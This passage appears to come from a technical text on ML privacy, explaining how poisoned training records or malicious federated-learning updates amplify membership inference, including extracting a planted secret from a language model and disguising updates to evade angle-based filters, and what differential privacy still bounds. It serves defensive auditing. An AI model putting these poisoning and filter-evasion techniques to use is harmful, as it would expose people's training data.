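The attacker adds training records chosen so that the model's answer depends on whether the target record is in the training data. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier gives each example the majority label of the k most similar training records. Suppose k = 3 and the target image is correctly labelled "cat". The attacker adds two copies of the image, one labelled "cat" and one "dog", and a third image that is almost identical and also labelled "dog". If the target is in the training data, its three nearest neighbours are the target itself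 and the two copies. Two of these are labelled "cat", so the classifier outputs "cat". If it is not, the near-identical image takes its place and the output is "dog". The attacker can therefore learn whether the target was used in training by asking the trained model to classify the image once.

The approach also works on neural networks, although they behave less predictably. With eight poisoned images in the CIFAR-10 training set (0.02% of the data), the attackers detected 59% of target images at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, compared with 7% without poisoning. In a language model, 64 poisoned sentences reduced the median number of guesses needed to extract a planted six-digit secret from 9,018 to 230. Poisoning did the most harm to records that were previously the hardest to detect. An attacker who supplied half the data could make membership inference about eight times more precise for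 everyone else's records at once.

Secure aggregation and other cryptographic protections do not stop these attacks, because the attacker needs no access to other people's updates. The attacker follows the protocol and only chooses bad data. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that cryptographic guarantees protect less than they seem to when participants can choose their inputs freely.

In federated learning, malicious workers can attack in every round to learn whether an honest worker holds a particular record. In *Find a Scapegoat* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2025), the attackers compute gradients on target records with wrong labels. If an honest worker holds one of those records, its own training keeps correcting the model's answer, and the attackers can see this in the next model; otherwise the answer stays wrong. To get past filters, the attackers mix in gradients from correctly labelled examples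 until their update's angle to the honest updates is no larger than the angles between honest updates.

Mo and colleagues tested this on four datasets. Attackers who only watched were usually right slightly more often than a coin flip, while those who poisoned the training were right in most cases, even against the median, the trimmed mean and added Gaussian noise. A filter they proposed, which drops the updates with the largest average angle to the others, usually reduced the attack's success but rarely brought it close to chance. They tested the filter and the noise separately. The two may work less well together, because strong noise in a large model makes almost every pair of updates nearly perpendicular, so the angles are of little use for identifying malicious participants.

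The aim of this kind of poisoning is to leave overall accuracy alone, so a designer who watches only accuracy would not notice it.

### What differential privacy still guarantees

Differential privacy limits membership inference even if an attacker has poisoned all the other records, because the guarantee covers every possible dataset. The privacy accounting over many rounds also holds when each round's model depends on earlier messages, so malicious workers who steer the model don't weaken the guarantee.

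The same limit shows that the noise in the tests by Mo and colleagues gave at most weak protection. If half of the tested records are members, an attacker can be right at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε) of the time, which is 73% at ε = 1. An attacker can be right 90% of the time only if ε is at least 2.2.

The privacy guarantee still depends on noise that the attackers can't remove, so systems with noise shares or shared seeds have to account for malicious workers who withhold or reveal theirs.

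When a trusted server adds noise after taking a median, malicious workers can also cause the worst case that the noise has to cover. If 50 honest workers send −1 and 41 send +1, ten malicious workers can send +1 and make the count 51 to 50, as in the earlier example with 101 workers. A single honest worker can then flip the median, so noise scaled to how much the median usually moves would be too small.

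Many teams also test privacy empirically by running a membership attack on the trained model. This gives a lower limit on ε, because the ratio of the detection rate to the false alarm rate can't exceed e^ε when δ is negligible. Poisoning can raise that limit. In the CIFAR-10 results, which come from models trained without DP, the attack without poisoning detects 7% of members at a false alarm rate of 0.1%, which implies an ε of at least 4.2. With eight poisoned images, the same test implies an ε of at least 6.4.

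A test that assumes honest workers can make a system look more private than it is. Tests with planted secrets, like the one Google's engineers relied on for text selection, have the same weakness unless the tester also plants poisoned records. Some audits do poison the data, but they measure leakage about the poisoned records, whereas the risk here is to everyone else's data.

A designer should run the membership test with as many malicious workers as the robust rule is meant to tolerate, and let them adapt to the rule. The designer should report the detection rate at a low false alarm rate, because average attack accuracy can be low even when the attacker identifies a few records with near certainty. A large difference between the results with and without malicious workers is a warning sign, even if the model's accuracy is the same in both tests. A small difference is much weaker evidence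 that the records are safe, because a stronger attack may exist and only the calculated ε covers untried attacks.
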